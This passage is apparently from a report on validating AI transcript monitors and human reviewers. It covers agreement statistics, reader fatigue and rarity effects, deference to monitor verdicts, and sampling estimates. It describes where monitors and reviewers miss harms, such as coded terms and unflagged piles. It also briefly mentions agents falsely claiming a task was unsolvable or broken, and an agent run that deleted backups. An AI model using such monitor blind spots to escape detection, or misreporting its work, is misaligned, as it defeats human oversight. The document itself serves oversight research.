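Calculating recall requires knowing which transcripts are really harmful. When developers don't know this, they often give the same transcripts to two reviewers and report how often the reviewers agree. For rare harms, the raw percentage of agreement is close to meaningless.

Suppose that two reviewers each read the same 10,000 transcripts. Each flags ten, and five of these are the same.

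| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer passes | 5 | 9,985 |

The two reviewers agree on 9,990 transcripts, or 99.9%, yet each rejects half of the other's flags. Agreement would still be 99.9% if the second reviewer had passed every transcript without reading it.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance. If P is the share of transcripts on which they agree and C is the share on which they would agree if each had flagged the same number at random, then kappa = (P − C) ÷ (1 − C). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here P is 99.9% and each reviewer flags 0.1% of transcripts, so C is 0.001² + 0.999², or 99.8002%, and kappa is about 0.50. If one reviewer had skipped the work and flagged nothing, kappa would be 0.

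In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge and two experts decided whether about 90 counselling replies were harmful. The judge agreed with the first expert on 86.8% of replies and with the second on 80.0%, but its kappa was lower with the first expert (0.33) than with the second (0.39). The study's precision and recall figures imply that the first expert considered 82 of 91 replies harmful. A judge that called every reply harmful would therefore have agreed with this expert 90% of the time, more often than the actual judge did, but its kappa would have been zero.

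Kappa can be low even when both reviewers are good, a weakness statisticians call the kappa paradox. The table below shows results for two reviewers who each have 90% recall and 99% specificity and whose mistakes are unrelated.

| Harm rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 96.4% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 98.0% | 0.01 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. As harm becomes rarer, false alarms make up most of their flags, and they rarely raise the same ones. Raw agreement rises while kappa falls sharply. Neither number alone describes the reviewers, so a study should also report how common harm was in its sample and how many flags the reviewers shared. Many papers call any kappa above 0.6 "substantial" regardless of the harm rate. A kappa of 0.7 from a sample that is half harmful is weak evidence of how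 the same reviewers would do on ordinary traffic.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

We can also use the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many harms both missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

In the example, the second reviewer found five of the first reviewer's ten harms, which suggests that the second reviewer's recall is about 50%. If the ten harms the second reviewer found are half of all the harms, there are 20 in total. The general formula multiplies the two reviewers' counts and divides by the number of harms both found, which here gives 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20. Together they found 15, so about five remain in the transcripts that both passed. The estimate is rough because only five flags are shared, and a standard 95% interval for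 the total runs from the 15 already found to about 26.

The method assumes that every flag is real. If the ten flags that only one reviewer raised were all false alarms, there would be only five harms, and each reviewer would have found all of them. Somebody therefore has to decide which of the disputed flags are real before doing the calculation.

It also assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, which is harder to check. Suppose there were actually 40 harms. Twenty were in plain language, and each reviewer found a random half of them. The other 20 used coded terms that neither reviewer knew. The reviewers would still flag ten each and share five, so the estimate would still be 20, because the overlap doesn't reflect harms that neither reviewer can recognize. The estimate will also be too low in less extreme cases, where some harms are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard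 for everyone, because the reviewers will share more flags than their average recall would suggest.

Transcript reviewers are likely to share blind spots. They usually work from the same policy, and if it has no category for a problem, as with the coffee-ordering agent's scoring sheet, they may all miss it. Two AI monitors may have been trained on similar data. A person who sees the monitor's verdict before reading the transcript isn't an independent reader. Once reviewers have ruled out false alarms, it is therefore safer to treat a capture-recapture estimate as a rough minimum.

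### How far people and AI judges agree

Several recent studies have measured agreement on AI conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers labelled 560 messages by hand for 28 features, such as delusional thinking or a chatbot's claim to be sentient, to check an AI judge that read all 391,562 messages. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six people whether 90 chatbot replies broke particular rules. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians rate how safely chatbots handled 90 simulated conversations, most involving users at some risk of suicide. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gave three psychiatrists 360 chatbot replies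 to evaluate, all written in response to invented messages about mental health.

The studies used different statistics, but each is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 when the ratings carry no common information.

| Study | Between people | Between AI judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.81 |
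| Jafari and colleagues | 0.09 to 0.30 | not tested |

In the three studies that tested both, AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found the same with three people, two AI judges and a balanced set of 80 examples. The kappa between judges and people was 0.71 for the models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers. Agreement was lower in older results, such as *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), where AI judges agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time overall and less than 60% of the time on self-harm.

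These samples contain far more harm than ordinary traffic, and by the arithmetic above, the same reviewers would probably have a much lower kappa on a random day's transcripts. Agreement also drops when researchers pick difficult cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people labeled prompts chosen from those a strong safety classifier had misclassified. Their kappa was 0.55, and 27.5% of the prompts had their original harmful-or-harmless label reversed. A review queue may resemble this sample more than the easy ones, since monitors tend to send people the borderline cases.

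Reviewers with professional training also disagree. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they considered about half of the replies undesirable, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Doctors disagree when they review patients' records, too.

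A judge can agree well with people overall and still miss many of the worst cases. Bentley and colleagues tested four AI judges, which caught between 77% and 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. They missed the other 15% to 23%, which is substantial for advice to suicidal users, and the headline agreement of 0.81 does not show this. The study came from Spring Health, which developed the test and employed the raters.

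For the rarest and most serious labels, Moore and colleagues instead read the messages that the AI judge had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). These percentages measure only precision. To limit false alarms, the researchers had accepted a flag for these labels only when the judge gave a score of at least nine out of ten, knowing that this would lower recall. The logs may well have contained more than 69 messages with suicidal thoughts.

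AI judges also disagree with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found kappas between 0.47 and 0.66 for pairs of automated safety judges, though the judges' averages over many samples showed broadly similar trends. A developer that switches judges may therefore see a similar ranking of models but a different list of harmful transcripts. Running one judge several times is no substitute for using different judges, because it would mostly reproduce the same mistakes. In Bentley and colleagues' study, each judge agreed with its own earlier ratings at 0.92 or above.

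### Error, vague policy and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why reviewers disagree. Reviewers may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, the policy may be ambiguous, or reviewers may hold different views about what is harmful.

One of the test conversations from the coffee-ordering agent shows how all three can lead to the same label. A customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Suppose the agent does so without a warning, and three reviewers pass the transcript as harmless. One didn't notice that the order contained milk. Another noticed but found nothing in the policy about warnings. The third thinks that adults who know about their allergies can order what they like. The developer can address the first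 reviewer's mistake through training or quality checks and the second's uncertainty by rewriting the policy, but it has to decide whose view should count when a reviewer disagrees as the third does.

To find such patterns, Oesterling and colleagues trained a simple model to predict each reviewer's labels from features of the conversation, then looked for rules that some reviewers followed and others didn't. They applied this method to DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study disagreement (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). In its smaller part, 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation.

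Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. These raters had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the chatbot. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts' reference labels treated these replies as safe, but the policy didn't clearly settle either case. Ratings also differed between groups. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot gently moved on to Mount Everest, millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe.

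These causes are hard to tell apart from the labels alone. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, including people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. A sincere rater with an unusual standard can look much the same. In Jafari and colleagues' study, one psychiatrist gave 332 of 360 replies a score of two out of five for how well the chatbot explained its limits. A quality filter might well have rejected these ratings. But the psychiatrist explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, which hardly any replies did. A colleague thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be a therapist. This colleague gave 170 replies a four, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a two.

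The psychiatrists had used a detailed rubric and spent 90 minutes practising together. They disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those about attention deficit disorder. Some of the low agreement may be a statistical effect, because measures of this kind fall when the replies are all of similar quality, just as kappa falls when harm is rare. But that can't explain a consistent gap of 1.7 points between two experts on a five-point scale. The study shows that such differences can persist after training, but it included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common they are.

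### Which remedies help

Clearer definitions are the obvious remedy for a vague policy. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians reached an agreement score of 0.77 using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had provided a crisis helpline, along with training and feedback after every 30 conversations. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study instead gave broad scores for qualities such as empathy and correctness. The studies differ in too many other ways to credit the form alone, but people may agree more readily about whether a reply includes a helpline number than about how empathetic it sounds.

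Specific rules make reviewers agree more, partly by settling disputes in advance. If changing the subject is acceptable under the policy, reviewers who think it harmful will learn to mark it as safe. The labels become more consistent, but the harm rate then depends on what the policy's writers decided.

AI judges can apply long definitions more consistently than people. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three AI models that read the same detailed definitions were unanimous more often than three people in all three categories of harm tested. The researchers examined 91 cases where the human and AI majorities disagreed and found two systematic human errors. One was filing a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, instead of judging it against the definition provided. The AI models' unanimity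 is weaker evidence that they were right, since models with similar training may misread a definition in the same way.

Double reading is a better remedy for careless mistakes, but its effect depends on what the developer does when reviewers disagree. The table again assumes a million transcripts with 100 harms, and reviewers with 90% recall and 99% specificity whose mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Harms flagged | False alarms | Precision |
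|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flag if either of two reviewers does | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Flag only if both do | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Requiring two reviewers to flag a transcript misses nine more harms than relying on one, but removes 99% of the false alarms. In practice it would remove fewer false alarms, because some harmless transcripts look alarming to every reviewer.

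Reading each transcript twice is usually a poor way to find more harms in a random sample. A team with time for 10,000 readings can read 10,000 transcripts once or 5,000 twice. If each reading has 50% recall, a second reading raises recall to 75%, but on half as many transcripts, so the team finds a quarter fewer harms. At 90% recall, it finds 45% fewer. A second reading is more useful when the team has no more transcripts to read, as with a short queue of flagged transcripts, or when it wants to measure how much the reviewers miss.

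Adjudication catches many careless errors with little extra work. In the example of two reviewers, the adjudicator would read only ten of the 10,000 transcripts. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter version, in which a sceptical verifier tried to refute every suspected defect. Of 147 suspicions in one batch, 85 survived and the verifier explicitly refuted 22. But an adjudicator sees only what at least one reviewer flagged, so adjudication can't catch harms that both reviewers missed.

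Adjudication and majority voting are less suitable when reviewers differ in their values, because they replace a real division of opinion with a single answer. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in the DICES data had recognisable objections that disappeared in the majority vote. Averaging can be worse because it may produce a score that no reviewer would defend, such as a three when one psychiatrist gives a reply four and another gives it two.

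Alternatively, the developer can report how much the reviewers disagree. In the example of two reviewers, it could say that both flagged five transcripts in 10,000 and at least one flagged 15. The visible harm rate is therefore three times as high if one reviewer's flag is enough as it is if both must agree, even before allowing for harms that both missed. Reporting both figures keeps readers from mistaking a change of reviewers for a change in the model, but the developer still needs a rule for what to do about disputed transcripts.

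### Validating an AI monitor

Developers check an AI monitor by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so any flaw in those labels affects the result. Dubois and colleagues describe a procedure for this in their guide to log analysis, which calls the monitor a "scanner". The developer runs the monitor, has people label a sample of its results, and calculates measures such as precision and recall.

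They recommend that the sample include unflagged transcripts, every category the monitor can assign, and cases where the monitor was uncertain. For rare behaviour, a developer can first run a broader monitor and label what it finds, or write artificial examples. Ideally, the human reviewers should not know how the monitor classified the transcripts or what result the researchers expect. The developer should repeat the whole check whenever it changes the model behind the monitor, because a different model may interpret the same instructions differently.

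A sample of this kind can give a misleading estimate of precision. Suppose the developer labels 200 harmful and 200 harmless transcripts, and the monitor flags 180 of the harmful ones and two of the harmless ones. Its precision is 99% on this sample, but on traffic with one harm in 10,000, it would be the 0.9% calculated earlier. Recall and specificity are better guides, as long as the harmful and harmless transcripts in the sample each resemble those in real traffic.

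Dubois and colleagues call the right size for a validation sample an open question. The rule of three partly answers it for specificity. If the monitor makes no mistakes on 200 harmless transcripts, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 15,000 false alarms per million transcripts. Recall is even harder to measure on real traffic. In the million-transcript example, the monitor misses ten harms among the 989,911 transcripts it passes, and a random sample of 200 passed transcripts would have a 0.2% chance of including even one of them. Developers therefore have to measure recall on artificial or previously known harms and hope that the monitor handles unknown ones equally well.

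The monitor in the guide's example, which looked for refusals in computer-security puzzles, had a much easier target. One researcher labelled 400 samples, and the monitor scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is 1 when both are perfect. While reading transcripts to review these results, the researchers noticed that some agents had given up, claiming that the puzzle was unsolvable or the environment was broken. The definition of an indirect refusal did not cover this behaviour, and the F1 score did not reflect the gap because it measured how closely the monitor matched the researcher's labels. The researchers added the behaviour to the definition and ran the monitor again.

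## Do reviewers miss more when harm is rare or they are tired?

The calculations so far assume a reviewer's recall is fixed, at 90% for example, but the same person may catch a harm in one queue and miss it in another. Psychologists have studied two reasons for this, which people often confuse. The *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection as someone spends longer on a task, while the *low-prevalence effect* is a fall caused by the rarity of what they are looking for. Rarity can affect even a well-rested reviewer on the first transcript of the day, and taking a break doesn't change how rare harm is.

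### The clock test and the reader's threshold

During the Second World War, British radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines and missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, reported in 1948, people watched a hand move round a dial for two hours and had to notice when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

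It is less clear what declines. In signal detection theory, each transcript leaves a reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Misses could then rise for two reasons. If the reviewer becomes worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, misses rise with no compensating fall in false alarms. If the threshold rises instead, the reviewer discriminates as well as before but needs more evidence to flag a transcript, so misses rise and false alarms fall.

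Two teams applied the theory to vigilance in 1963 and disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory found a higher threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found worse discrimination. Klein and Feltmate also discuss the possibility that people stop paying attention for a while, which would be hard to distinguish from a mixture of these two effects.

### Why people miss rare things

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial search task. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In such experiments people can usually look at the target for as long as they like, whereas on Mackworth's clock it could vanish before they noticed it.

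*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading explanation, which involves two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and the other is how long they will search before giving up. When nearly every search comes up empty, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. Some misses may also be slips by people so used to answering "no" that they do it too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a cause in some circumstances, and an undo button might be enough to fix it.

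People seem to adjust to how rare each kind of target is, even when targets in general are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. Still, seeing many rude replies may do little to help reviewers spot a rare attempt to manipulate a user.

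Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening service, spread over nine months so that only about 1% of cases had cancer. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

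False positives were lower at work than in the laboratory (20% compared with 27%), as a higher threshold would predict, but the difference could be due to chance. A higher threshold probably doesn't explain all the extra misses. Under the standard version of signal detection theory, readers who raised their threshold just enough to cut false positives from 27% to 20% would have missed about 17% of the cancers, not the 30% they did miss. Giving up the search sooner might account for the rest, but so might some other difference between the hospital and the laboratory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of rarity from that of the setting. They argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists should have tried harder with what looked like real patients.

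If transcript reviewers behave the same way, testing them on a set in which half the transcripts are harmful will overstate their recall. A developer might measure 88% recall on the test but get 70% in the ordinary queue. It would then need about a quarter more clean transcripts to support the same upper bound on the harm rate. If recall fell from 92% to 27%, as in the game, it would need 3.4 times as many.

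The rate of harm that matters here is the rate in the reviewer's own queue, which a monitor can change. In the earlier example of a monitor reading a million transcripts, only 0.9% of the flags were correct, so reviewers reading the flagged transcripts would find harm about as rarely as the radiologists found cancer. A monitor with fewer false alarms would save reading time and might also improve the reviewers' recall.

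### The trial of case order in breast screening

In England, two people read every screening mammogram. If both read a batch in the same order and their attention fades, they will be least attentive to the same women's mammograms. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether reversing the order for one reader would catch more cancers. They randomised 37,688 batches of mammograms from 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. The centres detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about 5% in the number of cancers found.

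The trial also recorded how each reader's decisions changed through a batch. Readers wanted to call back 6.4% of women for further tests at the start and 4.6% by the 40th case, but they found cancer at the same rate throughout. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, extended the analysis to sessions of up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening to estimate what readers had missed. The share of cancers that readers found did not fall, while the call-back rate dropped from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case dropped from 74 seconds to 55.

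Readers therefore became quicker and more reluctant to call women back, without measurably missing more cancers. This is possible if they start with a very low threshold for recall. The programme called back nearly five women for every cancer it found, so a slightly stricter reader would mostly stop recalling women with only faint signs of disease. In an observational study of 610,104 women in Norway, readers found 5% fewer cancers and produced 19% fewer false positives over the first 100 cases of a session. Norwegian readers may have started with a stricter threshold, but differences between the two screening populations could also explain the result.

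The trial doesn't contradict Evans and colleagues, because cancer was equally rare in both arms and so the trial could not test the effect of rarity. It does conflict with the clock test and the decades of laboratory work that followed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished, that readers can choose their own breaks, and that they care about finding disease. In a small study of airport baggage screeners, detection declined with time mainly when the bags came quickly. A transcript reviewer with a demanding hourly quota may therefore be more likely to miss harm than one who works longer at their own pace. The difference between laboratory and workplace is also a reason for caution about the low-prevalence effect, since Evans and colleagues had to compare results from one with results from the other.

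### Do results from images apply to long transcripts?

A transcript stays on the screen, as a mammogram does, so the trial is probably a better guide than Mackworth's clock to how tiredness affects transcript review. Rarity of harm could raise the miss rate more for long transcripts than for images. Expert radiologists can sometimes sense within a quarter of a second that something is wrong with an image. Nobody can do this with an agent run of several hundred steps, and a reader who stops early may never reach a harmful command, such as one that deleted the backups.

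Harm also comes in degrees, which may reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items that varied on a continuous scale. As one category became rarer, people who received no feedback began to include milder cases in it. In later experiments, feedback pushed people the other way, towards a stricter standard. In search tasks, withholding feedback usually removed the strict bias without producing a clearly lenient one.

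Transcript reviewers often don't learn whether they were right. As a model improves, they might start to flag replies they would once have passed, and a company could report a steady harm rate while the real rate fell. Mixing some old transcripts back into the queue each month would show whether the reviewers' standard had changed.

There is little evidence about harms as rare as those that worry AI developers most. Caruso and colleagues collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications, and their "low prevalence" conditions had targets in 1% to 30% of searches. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts is a hundred times rarer than the bottom of that range. There is also little research on text. In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) studied a similar job, in which pairs of people choose research papers from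 their abstracts. They aimed to measure how often people wrongly include or exclude a paper, not whether rarity or tiredness causes these errors.

Recent studies of people checking AI agents suggest other reasons why reviewers miss problems in a long record. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. They tested the code and looked at its results, but none of their checks produced the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. A review team that rechecks only the transcripts its members feel unsure about would therefore miss many of its own mistakes.

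Shorter or better-organised records may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in a display that listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In both studies, people checked particular tasks rather than reading thousands of mostly harmless records. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks, and that studies of real workplaces are only beginning.

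### Deference to the machine's verdict

A reviewer who knows the monitor's verdict may accept it instead of checking. The evidence for this in transcript review is mostly indirect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that displays focused on the agent's steps gave people useful context but could also help them justify relying too much on the agent. Deference may also partly explain why people confirmed so many false alarms in the study of industrial vibration, but those cases were deliberately difficult.

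The English screening trial offers a rough comparison for deference between people. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision. The cancer detection rate was 0.88% both in those centres and in the 16 where the second reader could not. This gives no sign that seeing a colleague's decision made readers miss more cancers, but the centres were not randomly assigned, and readers may defer differently to a machine than to a colleague.

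Deference to the monitor would do particular damage when a developer checks the unflagged transcripts to find out what the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor catches 80 of 100 harms, and people confirm all 80 and then read every unflagged transcript. With 90% recall, they would find 18 of the other 20, and the developer would estimate the monitor's recall at 80 out of 98, or 82%. If knowing that the monitor had passed these transcripts lowered the readers' recall to 50%, they would find only 10, and the estimate would rise to 89% even though the monitor had caught the same 80 harms.

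Developers can hide the verdict and mix flagged transcripts with unflagged ones, so that reviewers can't guess the verdict from the queue. But mixing also makes harm rarer. If eight of 40 flagged transcripts are harmful, adding 40 unflagged ones cuts the share of harmful transcripts from 20% to about 10%.

When a monitor raises mostly false alarms, reviewers may read its flags less carefully. A reviewer who has dismissed 99 flags in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

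### Disturbing material and turnover

Some reviewers spend their days reading about child abuse, suicide and violence, and the work can harm them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit in which American content moderators said the job had damaged their mental health.

The experiments above can't show whether distress also makes reviewers less accurate, because they used clock hands, mammograms and computer code. Distress could plausibly reduce accuracy if upset reviewers skim or stop reading early. Others may become numb to the material and raise their threshold for calling it harmful.

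Distress may also reduce accuracy by making reviewers quit. Readers in the English trial had formal training and examined at least 5,000 cases a year. A team that keeps losing its members won't have that experience, so the reassuring results about long sessions may not apply to it. Experience seems to offer less protection against the effect of rarity, since the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had between five and 30 years of it.

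### Breaks, rotation and double reading

European rules require airport baggage screeners to take a break from continuous viewing every 20 to 30 minutes. Mackworth's results support this, but one study of working screeners found no difference in detection between those who stopped after 20 minutes and those who could continue for up to an hour. In the mammogram data, readers called back more women after a break without finding more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend that experts choose when to stop. This also seems sensible for transcript reviewers, who may need to step away from upsetting material at unpredictable times.

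Rotating reviewers between queues might help them detect rare harm. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who started with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. A developer could have reviewers start each shift with transcripts flagged by a precise monitor before they turn to a random sample. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and search in pairs. Only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

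Studies disagree about whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect. A second reader adds little if both readers give up early on the same long transcripts because harm is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve recall over double screening, so a developer that already pays for two readers may gain little by adding test cases.

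### Seeding the queue

A seeded transcript is a transcript known to be harmful that a developer places in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Many countries require something similar in airports, where *threat image projection* inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial.

Seeding can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Students found more of the Ts in these ordinary displays, with no increase in false alarms, when the researchers added 50 displays with a known T to every 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback after each added display. This heavy seeding raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. The researchers'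 last experiment suggests that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

The benefit did not spread to other targets. When students had to look for both T and O but every seeded display contained the same letter, they became no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that seeding drew people's first glances towards shapes that resembled the more frequently seeded letter. Seeding a transcript queue with violent threats may therefore not help reviewers detect subtle manipulation.

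If seeded harmful transcripts made up 10% of the queue, a reviewer who reads 1,000 real transcripts a day would also have to read 111 seeded ones. Without seeding, that reviewer would see one harmful transcript every ten days on average if the real harm rate is one in 10,000. Seeding at this level could make the work much more distressing.

Light seeding avoids this but gives an imprecise measurement. The table shows the exact 95% confidence interval when reviewers catch 90% of the seeded transcripts.

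| Seeded transcripts | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

Detecting a change in recall takes even more seeded transcripts. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 80%, a developer would need about 200 before the fall and another 200 after it, which at five a day means 40 working days for each set. Measuring each reviewer's recall separately takes longer still. Each radiologist in Evans and colleagues' hospital study saw about eight planted cases in nine months, and only about half of those had cancer. Even the whole group's recall of 70% has an uncertainty interval from 55% to 82%.

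These intervals are also valid only if seeded transcripts are as hard to spot as real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that airport screeners recognise some of the inserted images as artificial, and that others show weapons in places too obvious for a terrorist to choose. Transcripts that a developer writes for seeding may also be too blatant. Real harms from old logs would be more convincing, but a developer will have few examples of the rarest kinds, and only ones that someone has already caught.

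## How much can machine flagging, targeted sampling and extrapolation add?

When a log is too large for people to read in full, developers can review it in two phases. A monitor scores every transcript, then people read many of the high-scoring ones and a few random ones from the rest. This finds far more harm per hour of human reading than random sampling does, but it reveals much less about the harm the monitor missed.

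### A million transcripts in two piles

Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000,000 transcripts are harmful. A monitor flags 10,000 transcripts, including 80 of the harmful ones, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 0.8%. For simplicity, assume that human reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they read.

Reviewers who read 1,000 random transcripts from the whole log will find 0.1 harms on average, compared with eight if they read 1,000 flagged ones. The monitor therefore lets them find 80 times as many harms per hour of reading, even though more than 99% of its flags are false alarms.

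The other 20 harms are among the 990,000 unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of these has a 98% chance of containing none of the harms. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no harms is still compatible with a harm rate of 3 in 1,000, or 2,970 harms in all the unflagged transcripts. A developer that had also read every flagged transcript and found all 80 harms there would therefore know only that the monitor's recall was between about 3% (80 out of 3,050) and 100%.

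| Clean readings from the unflagged pile | Harms it could still contain | Lowest recall this allows | Chance that such a sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,970 | 3% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 297 | 21% | 82% |
| 40,000 | 74 | 52% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 73% | 12% |

To show that the monitor catches at least half of all harms, reviewers would need to read about 40,000 unflagged transcripts, four times the number of flagged ones, and find no harms. But a sample that large would more likely than not include at least one of the 20 harms there. Finding one would raise the bound from 74 to about 117 and lower the guaranteed recall to 41%.

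### Weighting what readers find

To estimate the total number of harms from both piles, an analyst has to allow for the different chances of selection. The standard method is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952. If a transcript had a chance π of selection, it stands for 1/π transcripts like it, so

estimated total = the sum of 1/π over all the harmful transcripts that people read.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 transcripts from each pile, which is 1 in 10 of the flagged transcripts and 1 in 990 of the unflagged ones. Each harm they find therefore counts as 10 if the transcript was flagged and 990 if it was not. They will typically find eight harms among the flagged transcripts and none among the others, for an estimate of 80. About 2% of the time they will also find an unflagged harm, raising the estimate to 1,070. The estimator is unbiased because these results average out at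 the true total of 100, but a single estimate is usually a little too low and occasionally more than ten times the true total.

The best way to divide the reading depends on whether the developer wants to estimate the total number of harms or find individual ones. Splitting 2,000 readings equally between the piles gives the estimated total a standard error of about 143 harms, compared with 224 for 2,000 random readings from the whole log. The estimate is most precise when each pile's share of the readings is proportional to its size times the standard deviation within it. Here that means reading about 330 flagged transcripts and 1,670 unflagged ones, which lowers the standard error to 119. But reviewers would find fewer than three harms on average in those transcripts, whereas 2,000 flagged transcripts would contain 16. A developer with both aims has to decide how many harms to leave unfound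 in exchange for a more precise estimate.

Dividing the unflagged transcripts by score helps a little. If 15 of the 20 missed harms were in the 90,000 transcripts that scored just below the threshold, treating those as a separate group would reduce the standard error to about 93. The worst case would barely change. About 1,000 of the readings would go to the lowest-scoring 900,000 transcripts, and even if reviewers found no harm in those 1,000, that group could still contain about 2,700 harms.

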